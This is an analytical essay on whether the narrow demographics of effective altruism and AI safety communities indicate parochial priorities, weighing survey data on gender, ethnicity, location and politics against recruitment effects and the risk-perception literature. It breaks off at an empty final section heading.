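# Demographic narrowness in effective altruism and AI safety as evidence of parochial priorities

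## The communities and the argument against them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with the resources available. Its members practice cause prioritization, which means ranking problems such as global poverty or the risks of artificial intelligence by how many resources each should get. The AI safety community is made up of the researchers, funders and organizations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Much of its work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The two groups partly overlap. AI ethics is a separate field, with its own conferences and authors, that studies harms such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions.

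EA and AI safety share people, money and ideas. Transformer's 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits EA with steering much talent and money into early AI safety research, and adds that many of the field's biggest names speak at EA conferences and share donors. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI by the foundation Open Philanthropy as of December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. EA and AI safety also share longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration, or one of the most important, in choosing how to do good. Anyone who accepts longtermism has a strong reason to worry about extinction, which would remove every later generation. People who reject it can also worry about extinction, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill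 everyone now alive.

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community as ethnographers, following its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their findings that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence, that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has a disproportionate effect on policy. Most members of the effective altruism and AI safety communities are male and white, lean left and live in a few rich countries. Critics infer that the communities' priorities, above all the weight they give to existential risk from AI, reflect the outlook of a small group.

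### Parochial priorities and the three premises

Priorities are parochial when their holders present them as serving everyone, but the ranking depends on the interests, experience or culture of a narrow group. A priority that few people share is unusual, but not necessarily parochial. Only a handful of astronomers track dangerous asteroids, for example, yet a farmer in Malawi has as much reason as they do to want the Earth spared. It would be parochial for the same astronomers to rank dark night skies above rural electrification in the name of humanity. The test is whether people with other lives and interests would reach the same ranking from the same evidence, and a majority's priorities can fail it too.

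The critics' argument has three premises:

1. The communities are narrow: their members come from a small range of backgrounds.
2. Background shapes which harms people notice and how highly they rank them.
3. The resulting priorities neglect harms that matter to people who are absent from the communities.

Transformer gives examples of the neglect: content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, women humiliated by deepfakes, and first-generation graduates struggling to find work. These people feel AI's effects most directly, and few of them work in AI safety. The essay also quotes the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which argued in 2025 that the prevailing way of talking about AI safety mainly benefits technology institutions and rich countries, and often puts "abstract future scenarios" ahead of harms that fall hardest on marginalized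 communities. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, adds that this matters outside the AI safety community because the community's ranking of catastrophic harms has shaped the safety frameworks that the leading AI developers publish.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that AI risk gets too much attention and money, because a community can neglect discrimination and still be right about the chance of extinction. A critic must also hold that attention and money given to one problem come at the expense of the other, and people on the two sides disagree about how much they do.

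### Four versions of the argument

The bluntest version of the argument attributes the communities' priorities to self-interest. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended an EA conference in Mountain View, California, in 2015 and came away worried that white male tech workers were shifting the movement's focus from global poverty to an AI apocalypse, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Matthews wrote that the movement's favored ideas "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members", in a passage excerpted in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made a similar argument in a 2016 New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". Crawford wrote, in lines quoted by Boing Boing, that the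 loudest voices on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) were affluent white men, and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". Crawford added that the threats had already arrived for people who face bias. The implied reasoning is that affluent people fear a machine takeover most because their money and status protect them from a biased sentencing or hiring algorithm but wouldn't protect them from a takeover.

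This account of motive doesn't fit EA's history well. Matthews granted that the movement began mostly with global poverty, which hardly threatens its members. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, also disputed the facts, saying that the early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers than CS majors, and that Wiblin had been studying genetics and economics. This is an insider's recollection rather than a count, and mathematicians and philosophers don't represent humanity as a whole either. Wiblin's reply also leaves room for a milder charge of self-interest. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from the research organization FAR AI, the activist Holly Elmore accused people in the field of persuading themselves that the work they enjoy is also the work that will save the world.

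The blind-spot version of the argument does not require anyone to be selfish. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarizes it as part of a quarrel between AI ethics and "Alignment", the paper's label for the side that worries most about uncontrollable AI. In this summary, AI ethics researchers see the Alignment side as a cloistered group of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds who think their own view is impartial and therefore miss the urgency of social problems they have not encountered. Bristow and colleagues report the charge without endorsing it, in a section on stereotypes that they go on to rebut. They accept that differences in background and privilege may drive some of the difference in values between the two sides, which would apply to the critics as much as to their targets.

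The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a related case in a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the society around it. The gap here is in expertise, so a team drawn from every continent could still have it if all its members were trained in machine learning. Gillian Hadfield, another of FAR AI's interviewees, gave the example that many AI safety researchers assume a common-sense list of "human values" that everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists see norms as something people keep producing as they deal with one another. In Nextgov's *Experts alone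 can't handle AI* (2023), researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison warned of similar blind spots beyond AI safety, among tech leaders and policymakers at large.

In the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object on grounds of legitimacy to what they call the techno-utopian approach. This is a mix of transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring posthuman forms of life), total utilitarianism (the view that the right act maximizes total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism. Their objection would stand even if the communities had made no mistake. They grant that being unrepresentative does not show a view to be wrong, but argue that letting a tiny minority decide which dangers humanity should accept is risky and undemocratic, because philosophers have not settled which moral theory is true. They place most of the field in Oxford,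 Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate support from millionaires and billionaires. The field's influence, they argue, extends beyond academic papers, since existential risk had already entered a report by the UN Secretary-General and a dedicated think tank was carrying the scholars' advice into the British government.

Cremer and Kemp's best example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity." On that definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. This is a good candidate for a parochial priority, since only someone who already prizes technological growth would group the two together. But Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would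 want to avoid extinction and that most moral theories support avoiding it. So the legitimacy objection applies most strongly to what counts as a good future and which remedies are acceptable (more safety research, a moratorium, mass surveillance), and much less to whether to prevent human extinction at all.

The last version of the argument is that people who share employers, funders and a Bay Area social scene tend to repeat one another's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 100 people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3. By a standard formula, their average is only about as reliable as that of three independent people (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3), and adding a thousand more people would barely help. The formula doesn't show the direction of the error, and a close-knit group could be too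 relaxed about AI as easily as too alarmed.

FAR AI's interviews are the most direct evidence that insiders see this problem. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what big mistakes the community had made. Eight said it was too insular. Two of them regretted how quickly colleagues dismissed AI ethics, two wanted more contact with academia, two thought people trained in computing and mathematics undervalued other disciplines, and two complained of off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Four of the 17 said that too few people thought independently and too many adopted the views of a few leaders such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen, an interviewee, suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Three said the community was too close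 to the big AI companies, where many safety researchers work.

These numbers are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. The sample was also skewed. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential group that several respondents criticized. Still, the interviewer found more dissent than expected. Seven respondents accepted the familiar story of takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two rejected it outright. That is less uniformity than groupthink would produce, although the interviewer had picked people partly for their diversity of opinion.

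Transformer's essay goes further and calls the insularity deliberate. It says researchers, executives and policymakers worked behind closed doors for years, partly because they feared publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. The essay draws on the same 17 interviews, so it is not independent evidence of how insiders judge their field. It does add other voices, including Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a program for people who make videos about AI safety. He doubts that a field without people like him can know what would benefit them. The essay also presents the case for staying small. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would take up everyone's grievances, drop existential risk, and squander the community's credibility as experts.

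### Does the origin of a belief matter?

Defenders can reply to much of this criticism that a belief's origin does not show that it is false. This reply best fits attacks on the field's ancestry. *Whose Safety?* follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing AI safety to a bundle of ideologies, including transhumanism, EA and longtermism, which they connect to eugenics. Bristow and colleagues report the response that preventing AI catastrophes is worthwhile whatever else the people who developed the idea believed. That response is correct but limited. Cremer and Kemp can accept it without weakening their own argument, since they never inferred falsehood from narrowness. For the other versions of the argument, the question is whether a belief's origin can at least lower confidence in it.

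Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief sometimes gives you reason to doubt that belief. Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. In one of the paper's thought experiments, you watch a short video, read data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video subliminally primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way, but they will not say which half. You may not have been primed, and pet therapy may work, but you now have a serious reason to think that you misread the evidence, and you cannot dismiss it by pointing to how compelling the data looked.

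Vavova draws a principle from cases like this: to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence accordingly, insofar as you can. A reason is independent if it relies on neither the belief in question nor the arguments for it. A researcher who learns that nearly everyone worried about AI shares the same background therefore cannot respond by repeating the case for AI risk. But the principle requires a positive reason to suspect error, not that anyone first prove their own reliability. The fact that most AI safety researchers are men, for example, is not such a reason until someone shows that being a man distorts judgments about AI, which is what the second premise claims. Training in computing might even put a person in a better position to judge. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*,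 describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying and can be a reason to investigate further, but does not justify giving the belief up.

### When narrowness counts as evidence

How far confidence should move depends on a comparison. Narrowness is evidence of parochial priorities only if it is more likely when priorities are parochial than when they are sound. Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. Treat "parochial" and "sound" as the only two possibilities, and start at 50% for each. Suppose a community with parochial priorities would turn out narrow with probability 0.9, and one with sound priorities with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the priorities are parochial, given that the community is narrow, is

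(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

Raising the 0.6 to 0.85 lowers the result to about 0.51, so the observer learns almost nothing from the community's narrowness.

Recruitment patterns make demographic narrowness weaker evidence of parochial priorities. AI safety needs people who understand machine learning, and both communities recruit heavily from computing and elite universities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as a whole as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men. A group that hired from that pool would look narrow even if it had ranked every problem correctly.

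The pool these communities recruit from may itself have parochial priorities. The same paper reports an argument that AI researchers in general are poised to neglect problems in India and other non-Western places, and someone persuaded by it should start with a probability above 50% that any priority from the field is parochial. Narrowness counts against EA and AI safety in particular only if it goes beyond what recruitment explains. If a community with sound priorities would be that narrow only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives a 75% probability that the community's priorities are parochial.

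## Who belongs, by gender, ethnicity, place and politics

The first premise, that the communities are narrow, is the easiest to check, at least for effective altruism. The research organization Rethink Priorities now runs the EA Survey, which has appeared every year or two since 2014. The 2024 wave, with 2,078 respondents, is the latest with published results. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, from February 2026, ends its trend lines there. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent EA, because the community's true makeup is unknown, but the researchers suspect that less involved people were less likely to answer.

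Men made up 68.8% of respondents and women 26.3%. Three quarters were White, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% had more than one racial or ethnic identity. The median age was 31. Of the 1,652 people who named a university, about 30% had attended one in the top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200.

The political gap is even wider than the gaps in gender, race and wealth that critics usually point to. Left-leaning respondents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than 15 to 1. About 70% placed themselves on the left or center-left, 11.9% in the center and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

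Of the sample, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, and half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Roughly five in six people worldwide live in low- and middle-income countries, so a resident of a rich country was more than 60 times as likely to be in the sample as a resident of a poorer one (93/7 × 5 ≈ 66).

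Some of the ethnic imbalance follows from this geography. Four fifths of the respondents live in the US, the UK or the rest of Europe, where most people are white. A community can therefore be fairly similar to the countries its members live in but very different from the world population. The world population is the fairer comparison because the critics object to priorities that are meant to serve everyone, and by that comparison EA is extremely narrow.

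Within the rich countries, members are more spread out than EA's reputation suggests. London had 6.7% of respondents, the San Francisco Bay Area 5.7%, Washington 3.8% and New York 3.3%, and most respondents lived outside the major hubs. But the survey counts a grantmaker and someone who donates once a year equally. On its five-point engagement scale, 72% of respondents in Oxford, 51% in Washington and 49% in London chose the top category, so influence over the movement is probably more concentrated than membership.

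### AI safety researchers

The evidence on AI safety is thinner. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The authors, who work at the company AE Studio, found nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. AE Studio promised $40 to charity for each eligible respondent and paid out about $3,720, enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 may not have met its criteria.

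Men made up 84% of the sample and outnumbered women about 9 to 1, which leaves roughly 7% who were neither or did not answer. Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. Berg and colleagues worry that the shortage of conservatives could hurt the field as more of its work becomes policy advocacy.

A sample of volunteers from one forum can easily misrepresent a field's makeup, and this one is more than two years old. Still, it was a nontrivial fraction of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If all 125 respondents did such work, they were between a fifth and two fifths of the total. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and many smaller groups, and 18% said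 they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. The survey did not cover non-technical work, which the same analysis put at another 500 full-time equivalents in 2025 and which may have a different makeup.

Recruitment from computing and physics may explain some of this narrowness. Men make up roughly 80% of software engineers and physicists, a ratio of 4 to 1, and about 60% of mathematicians, so a field that hired from software and physics without regard to gender would still be overwhelmingly male. The winter 2023–24 fellows at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, were also 4 to 1, but AE Studio's ratio of 9 to 1 is well above that. Applicants' research interests also fit this explanation. Among 719 MATS applicants in 2024 who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, leaned most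 toward men, and interest in AI governance leaned most toward women.

So the shortage of women in computing can account for most of the gender imbalance in AI safety, and perhaps all of it among recent entrants. It is a weaker explanation for the imbalance in EA, which also recruits people to fight malaria or improve the treatment of farm animals and has no special need for programmers. It also does not explain why either community has so few conservatives.

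### How far the field centers on the Bay Area

Several partial measures suggest that AI safety has at least two geographic centers, although critics often place it in the San Francisco Bay Area. No published count breaks down the field's jobs, organizations or money by city.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the AI safety and security vacancies that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in EA, advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. The vacancies came from 540 organizations. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, posted 253 of the vacancies (7%), and the UK government's AI Security Institute posted 215 (6%). Many jobs, especially senior ones, never appear on a public board, so these numbers are weak evidence of where the field's leaders work.

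Research output is similarly spread out. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026. MATS was the lead organization on 48, the Montreal institute Mila on 46 (a figure inflated by generous counting) and London-based Google DeepMind on 42. MATS splits its time between the two hubs, and its winter 2027 cohort is due to work mainly in Berkeley and London. In July 2026, Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* described the UK as gaining influence through its growing AI safety ecosystem.

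Having two centers, the UK and the Bay Area, could reduce correlated errors. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that too much concentration leads to groupthink, but it also sees distinct identities and priorities in the two places and credits the resulting debate with improving the work in both. The difference looks small to the Nigerian practitioner who wrote *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, who describes the field as a Western conversation with texts from Oxford and Berkeley and conferences in San Francisco and London.

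Funding seems to be more concentrated than jobs. Of the conference papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, while 10 acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder. This measure misses what companies and governments spend on their own staff, as well as the many safety papers that never go to a conference. Still, funding supports the worry that a few people set the agenda better than office locations do.

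The AI industry is concentrated in the Bay Area. *AI Engineering* (2026), a job board's count from April 2026, found that the region had 48% of the AI jobs with a usable location. The region's share would be 37% even if none of the board's unclassified listings were there. Bay Area Metro's *Bay Area leads AI careers* cites a finding that AI work is more than six times as common in Silicon Valley as in the US as a whole. Neither is a careful study of AI research, but they suggest that safety researchers cluster around San Francisco largely because the companies they want to influence are there, which makes the clustering weak evidence of parochialism.

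Country is different, because here AI safety is narrower than the field it recruits from. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, tracks which countries' authors write the most-cited tenth of articles each year:

| Authors' location | Top-cited AI safety articles | Top-cited AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 36% |
| China | 20% | 31% |
| Europe | 15% | 19% |

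The safety figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) and the others from its companion page, *The state of global AI research*, so they may not cover exactly the same period. American authors led Chinese authors narrowly in AI as a whole but by almost three to one in safety. The later update *Still a drop in the bucket* again found Chinese authors less common in safety than in AI overall. Both comparisons count only articles with English titles or abstracts, so language alone doesn't explain the difference unless Chinese safety researchers are especially likely to publish in Chinese.

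These counts define AI safety much more broadly than the community does. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. A community of about 1,100 full-time workers could have written only a small part of these. The dedicated safety organizations and their funders have links to only about 600 of the 2,300 conference papers, and their share has been shrinking as other researchers take up the subject. The people who publish on AI safety are thus a larger and more international group than the one critics have in mind.

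### Is diversity growing?

Defenders reply that the communities are becoming more diverse. For EA the reply holds for ethnicity and fails for gender.

| EA Survey | Men | Women | White | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 28 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 29 |
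| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 31 |

The share of respondents who are not White more than doubled in seven years, from 11.5% to 25%. The latest increase, from 2022 to 2024, came from a drop in responses that was steeper among White respondents. Their number fell by 43%, from 2,464 to 1,399, while the number of others fell by 33%, from 694 to 467. It is unclear from the survey whether the missing people left EA or just skipped the questionnaire.

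The share of men has barely moved since 2018, and women's share in 2024 was almost exactly what it had been in 2017. Yet women make up a larger share of people who joined EA recently than of people who joined long ago. This could mean that EA has become better at recruiting women, or that women leave sooner than men. If every year's newcomers were 30% women, and half of the women but 65% of the men remained after eight years, women would be about 25% of the older group (0.15 / (0.15 + 0.455)) even though recruitment had never changed. The flat overall trend fits the second explanation better. If recruitment had steadily improved and women had stayed as long as men, women's share of the whole community should have risen by now.

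Politically, the community has drifted toward the center without gaining conservatives. Fewer respondents chose "left" in 2024 than in 2022 and more chose "center-left", which led one reader of the results to suspect that leftists had quit over EA's scandals. Rethink Priorities checked this by tracking the people it could identify in both years. Of the 228 who chose "left" in 2022 and answered the question again, 27% had moved to "center-left". People on the left were about as likely to drop out of the survey (77%) as those in the center (74%). Center-right and right-leaning people dropped out a little more often (85% and 83%), but those two groups started with only 79 people combined.

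In AI safety, the best evidence of change comes from applications to MATS, which now takes about 120 fellows at a time. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports how many people of each gender applied, and how many passed the mentors' review, for four cohorts ending with summer 2026. It is one of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) introduces in an overview. The analyses are unsigned, but it is fairly safe to infer that MATS wrote them, because they use the program's internal application data and make recommendations for its next selection round.

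| Cohort | Women among applicants | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 126 of 517 (24.4%) | 14 of 47 (29.8%) |
| 8 | 228 of 845 (27.0%) | 12 of 56 (21.4%) |
| 9 | 205 of 700 (29.3%) | 21 of 68 (30.9%) |
| 10 | 430 of 1,373 (31.3%) | 30 of 107 (28.0%) |

Women's share of applicants rose by 7 percentage points between cohorts 7 and 10 (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 11), which is too large a rise to put down to chance. Among those who passed, the numbers are so small that the same interval runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 14. Women passed more often than men in cohort 7 (11.1% against 8.2%) and less often in cohort 10 (7.0% against 8.3%). If women in cohort 10 had passed at the men's rate, about 36 would have passed instead of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

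Gaps in the data further weaken the comparison. MATS did not directly record mentors' verdicts for cohorts 7 and 8, so "passed" is a stand-in measure there. Many applicants also have no recorded gender. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications in cohort 7 and 2,210 in cohort 10, so the table leaves out about 41% of applicants in cohort 7 and 38% in cohort 10. The ethnicity groups are smaller still, and MATS draws no firm conclusion about them.

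More women are trying to enter AI safety, but there is no sign yet that they make up a larger share of those selected. Newcomers also need years to reach positions where they can choose research agendas and distribute funding. In the winter of 2023–24, men outnumbered women 4 to 1 among MATS fellows and 12 to 1 among mentors.

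## Whether background predicts priorities

One way to test the second premise, that background shapes priorities, is to ask community members what they prioritize and check whether their answers vary by gender, ethnicity or country. In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 respondents rated a list of causes from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). AI risk and global health and poverty came out level at the top, and about 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. The survey also asked how EA should divide its resources. Rethink Priorities reports that respondents on average gave slightly more to near-term causes that help people (36.6%) than to longtermist causes (35.0%), which included global catastrophic risks, and gave 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals.

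### The EA Survey's regressions

The survey team used linear regression to find out which respondents favored which causes. The regression predicts a cause's rating, or its share of resources, by adding up contributions from several predictors. In 2024 the predictors were age, the year a respondent got involved in EA, being a student, being highly engaged, being white and being a man. Each coefficient estimates the difference associated with one predictor while holding the others fixed, so the coefficient on being a man compares men with women and non-binary people of the same age, ethnicity, engagement and so on.

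Engagement was by far the strongest predictor of how respondents divided resources among causes. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. Gender mattered less. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change, mental health and global poverty higher than men did, but being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to longtermist causes. Being white had no substantial relationship with how respondents divided resources.

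The 2022 survey, with about 3,000 respondents, provides more evidence for the critics' view. Each person's score was their average rating of four longtermist causes (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks) minus their average rating of global poverty and mental health. Being a man, being white and being young each predicted a higher score, though engagement again had the largest association. The 2024 regressions used different outcomes, so the weaker demographic results that year do not show that background has come to matter less.

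Much of the gender gap in priorities comes from causes that men rate lower. In 2022, men rated global poverty, mental health and animal welfare lower. In 2020, highly engaged men rated longtermist causes about the same as highly engaged women and non-binary people did, but rated near-term causes lower. This fits the critics' third premise, about neglected harms, better than it fits the idea that men exaggerate the danger from AI.

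Trends also count against a simple demographic explanation. AI risk has risen steadily in the ratings since the survey began asking about it, while respondents have become older and less white. If being white and young were the main reasons for caring about AI risk, its ratings should have fallen. But AI advanced so much in those years that the resulting concern could have hidden any such effect.

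The results by country are harder to interpret. Respondents in the UK and the rest of Europe rated AI risk higher than those in the US and the rest of the world did, which doesn't fit the view that the worry is a product of Silicon Valley. In 2024 the survey team initially included US residence as a predictor, then dropped it. In a more flexible model, the US was close to most other countries, and the apparent effect of living elsewhere came from a few countries far from the general trend, such as India and the Philippines.

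So comparing Americans with everyone else was misleading, but country may still matter. If anything, the result is weak evidence that members in poorer countries have different priorities, as critics would expect. But Brazil, India, China and the Philippines had, on average, fewer than 20 respondents each, and groups that small can have unusual averages by chance.

### What a more balanced membership would change

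Suppose men's share of EA fell from 68.8% to 50% and each group kept its present views. The community's average allocation to longtermist causes is the men's average times their share, plus everyone else's average times theirs. It would therefore move by

(0.688 − 0.50) × gap = 0.188 × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. Even if that gap were as large as the one between high and low engagement, 9.2 percentage points, the allocation would fall by only 0.188 × 9.2 ≈ 1.7 points, from 35.0% to about 33.3%.

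Critics can reasonably reply that the calculation assumes the new women would think like current women members, when people join EA partly because they agree with it. Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B hear about a community devoted to AI risk. In group A, 100 people rank AI risk first, compared with 50 in group B, and only those 150 people join. A survey of members would show complete agreement, and a regression would show that background made no difference. Yet people in group A were twice as likely to hold the view, and they make up two thirds of the community. Recruiting another 50 like-minded people from group B would balance the membership without changing its priorities.

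The same membership could also arise if background had no effect on priorities. If 1,000 people in group A but only 500 in group B heard about the community, and the 10% of each who ranked AI risk first joined, 100 members would come from A and 50 from B. A survey of members could not distinguish the two explanations, so testing them requires evidence about people who never joined, such as public polls.

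EA shows signs of this selection effect. A supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24 asked members whether they would have got involved if EA had not been working on the causes that interested them most at the time. Most (57.2%) thought they probably would have, but 31.5% thought they probably would not. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for losing interest in EA over the previous year, and people who had left altogether were unlikely to take the survey.

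Controlling for engagement can also hide the effect of background. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of men and 40% of other members were highly engaged. With the allocations above, that difference alone would make men's average allocation to longtermist causes about 1.8 points higher (0.2 × 9.2), but a regression that holds engagement fixed would attribute none of this gap to gender. People's priorities may also partly determine how engaged they are. One reader of the 2022 results objected that the survey's definition of engagement favors people who work directly in EA, so someone equally committed to reducing global poverty but employed outside the movement looks less engaged. The survey team agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but replied that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income also leaned toward longtermist causes.

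Background may also influence priorities through belief in longtermism. In the 2022 survey, men were more likely than others to agree that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. They were also more comfortable with interventions that have a low probability of a large impact, and more willing to be risk-neutral even if it raised the odds of achieving nothing. Respondents' average agreement with these three ideas, plus one about the future value of digital minds, correlated at 0.55 with their preference for longtermist causes (30% of the variance). A man who says he works on AI risk because of the expected value may be describing his reasons accurately, even though men are more likely than women to accept a low chance of success.

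Selection is stronger still among people who work on alignment, nearly all of whom presumably think AI is dangerous. Men and women in the field are more likely to differ in how they approach the problem. Berg and colleagues found that the women in their sample were keener than the men to make alignment more multidisciplinary. The women were also slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in a subject like computing or physics. This is consistent with critics' claim that the field is missing expertise.

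But only about a dozen women took part, and any percentage based on 12 people has a margin of error of up to 28 points. Berg and colleagues were also exploring many questions without fixed hypotheses, so a few differences would probably have turned up by chance. And more than 55% of all respondents shared the women's enthusiasm for other disciplines to some extent.

### The white male effect

Research on the general public largely avoids the selection problem, because pollsters question people whether or not they care about a hazard. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) surveyed 1,512 Americans by telephone, asking them to rate the health risks of 25 hazards, from cigarettes to nuclear power, on a four-point scale. White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women on all 25 hazards and than nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men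 and nonwhite women differed significantly on only one, stress. Biology is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between white men and white women, since it should produce the same gap among nonwhite people.

A minority of white men produced the effect. Flynn and colleagues removed the white men with the lowest risk ratings one at a time, and had to remove 246 of the 616 before the average for those remaining matched the rest of the sample. The 246 were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of the others. Controlling for income, education, politics and several other traits barely reduced the differences by race and gender. Flynn and colleagues suggested that the world may look safer to white men because they often create, manage and profit from its hazards,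 but acknowledged that their data could not fully test this.

The white male effect supports the second premise, because it links background to the perception of risk. It also complicates the self-interest version of the critics' argument, because if being a white man tends to make technological hazards look smaller, a community full of white men should worry too little about AI. Crawford's argument that affluent men overlook the harms they are sheltered from and fear the one that could reach them can partly account for this. The 1994 survey is consistent with the first half of that argument but did not test the second.

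The 246 are also a poor stand-in for effective altruists, who lean heavily left. Nearly two thirds of the 246 agreed that future generations can take care of themselves when facing risks from today's technologies, which is close to the opposite of longtermism. Later work makes demographics look even less decisive. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* traces the white male effect to cultural worldviews and mentions an earlier finding, from the follow-up national survey *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, that Asian men resemble white men in how they perceive certain risks. If worldview is the cause, EA's political makeup is a better guide to its blind spots than its gender or ethnic makeup.

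Men see less danger in AI as well. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that men perceived less risk than women in AI in general, in driverless cars and in AI for medical diagnosis. Conservatives, however, saw more risk in the two specific uses, the opposite of what one would expect from the 1994 survey. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* describes a survey of about 3,000 people in the US and Canada in which women were again more skeptical of AI, partly because women and men differ in their attitudes to risk and their exposure to it. According to Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers (quoted in Northeastern University, 2026), the gender gap in support for AI disappears when women are certain about its effects on employment.

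Bringing more women into AI safety might therefore make the field more worried about AI, but not necessarily more inclined to prioritize it. A woman who expects AI to take her job could rate it as very risky and still want charities to spend their money on malaria. The public surveys measure how risky people think AI is, while the EA Survey measures which causes they prioritize. This may be why women outside EA see more risk in AI than men do, while women in EA don't favor longtermist causes more than men do. The gap between men and women also doesn't show which group has misjudged the risk.

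### Would a more diverse group choose better?

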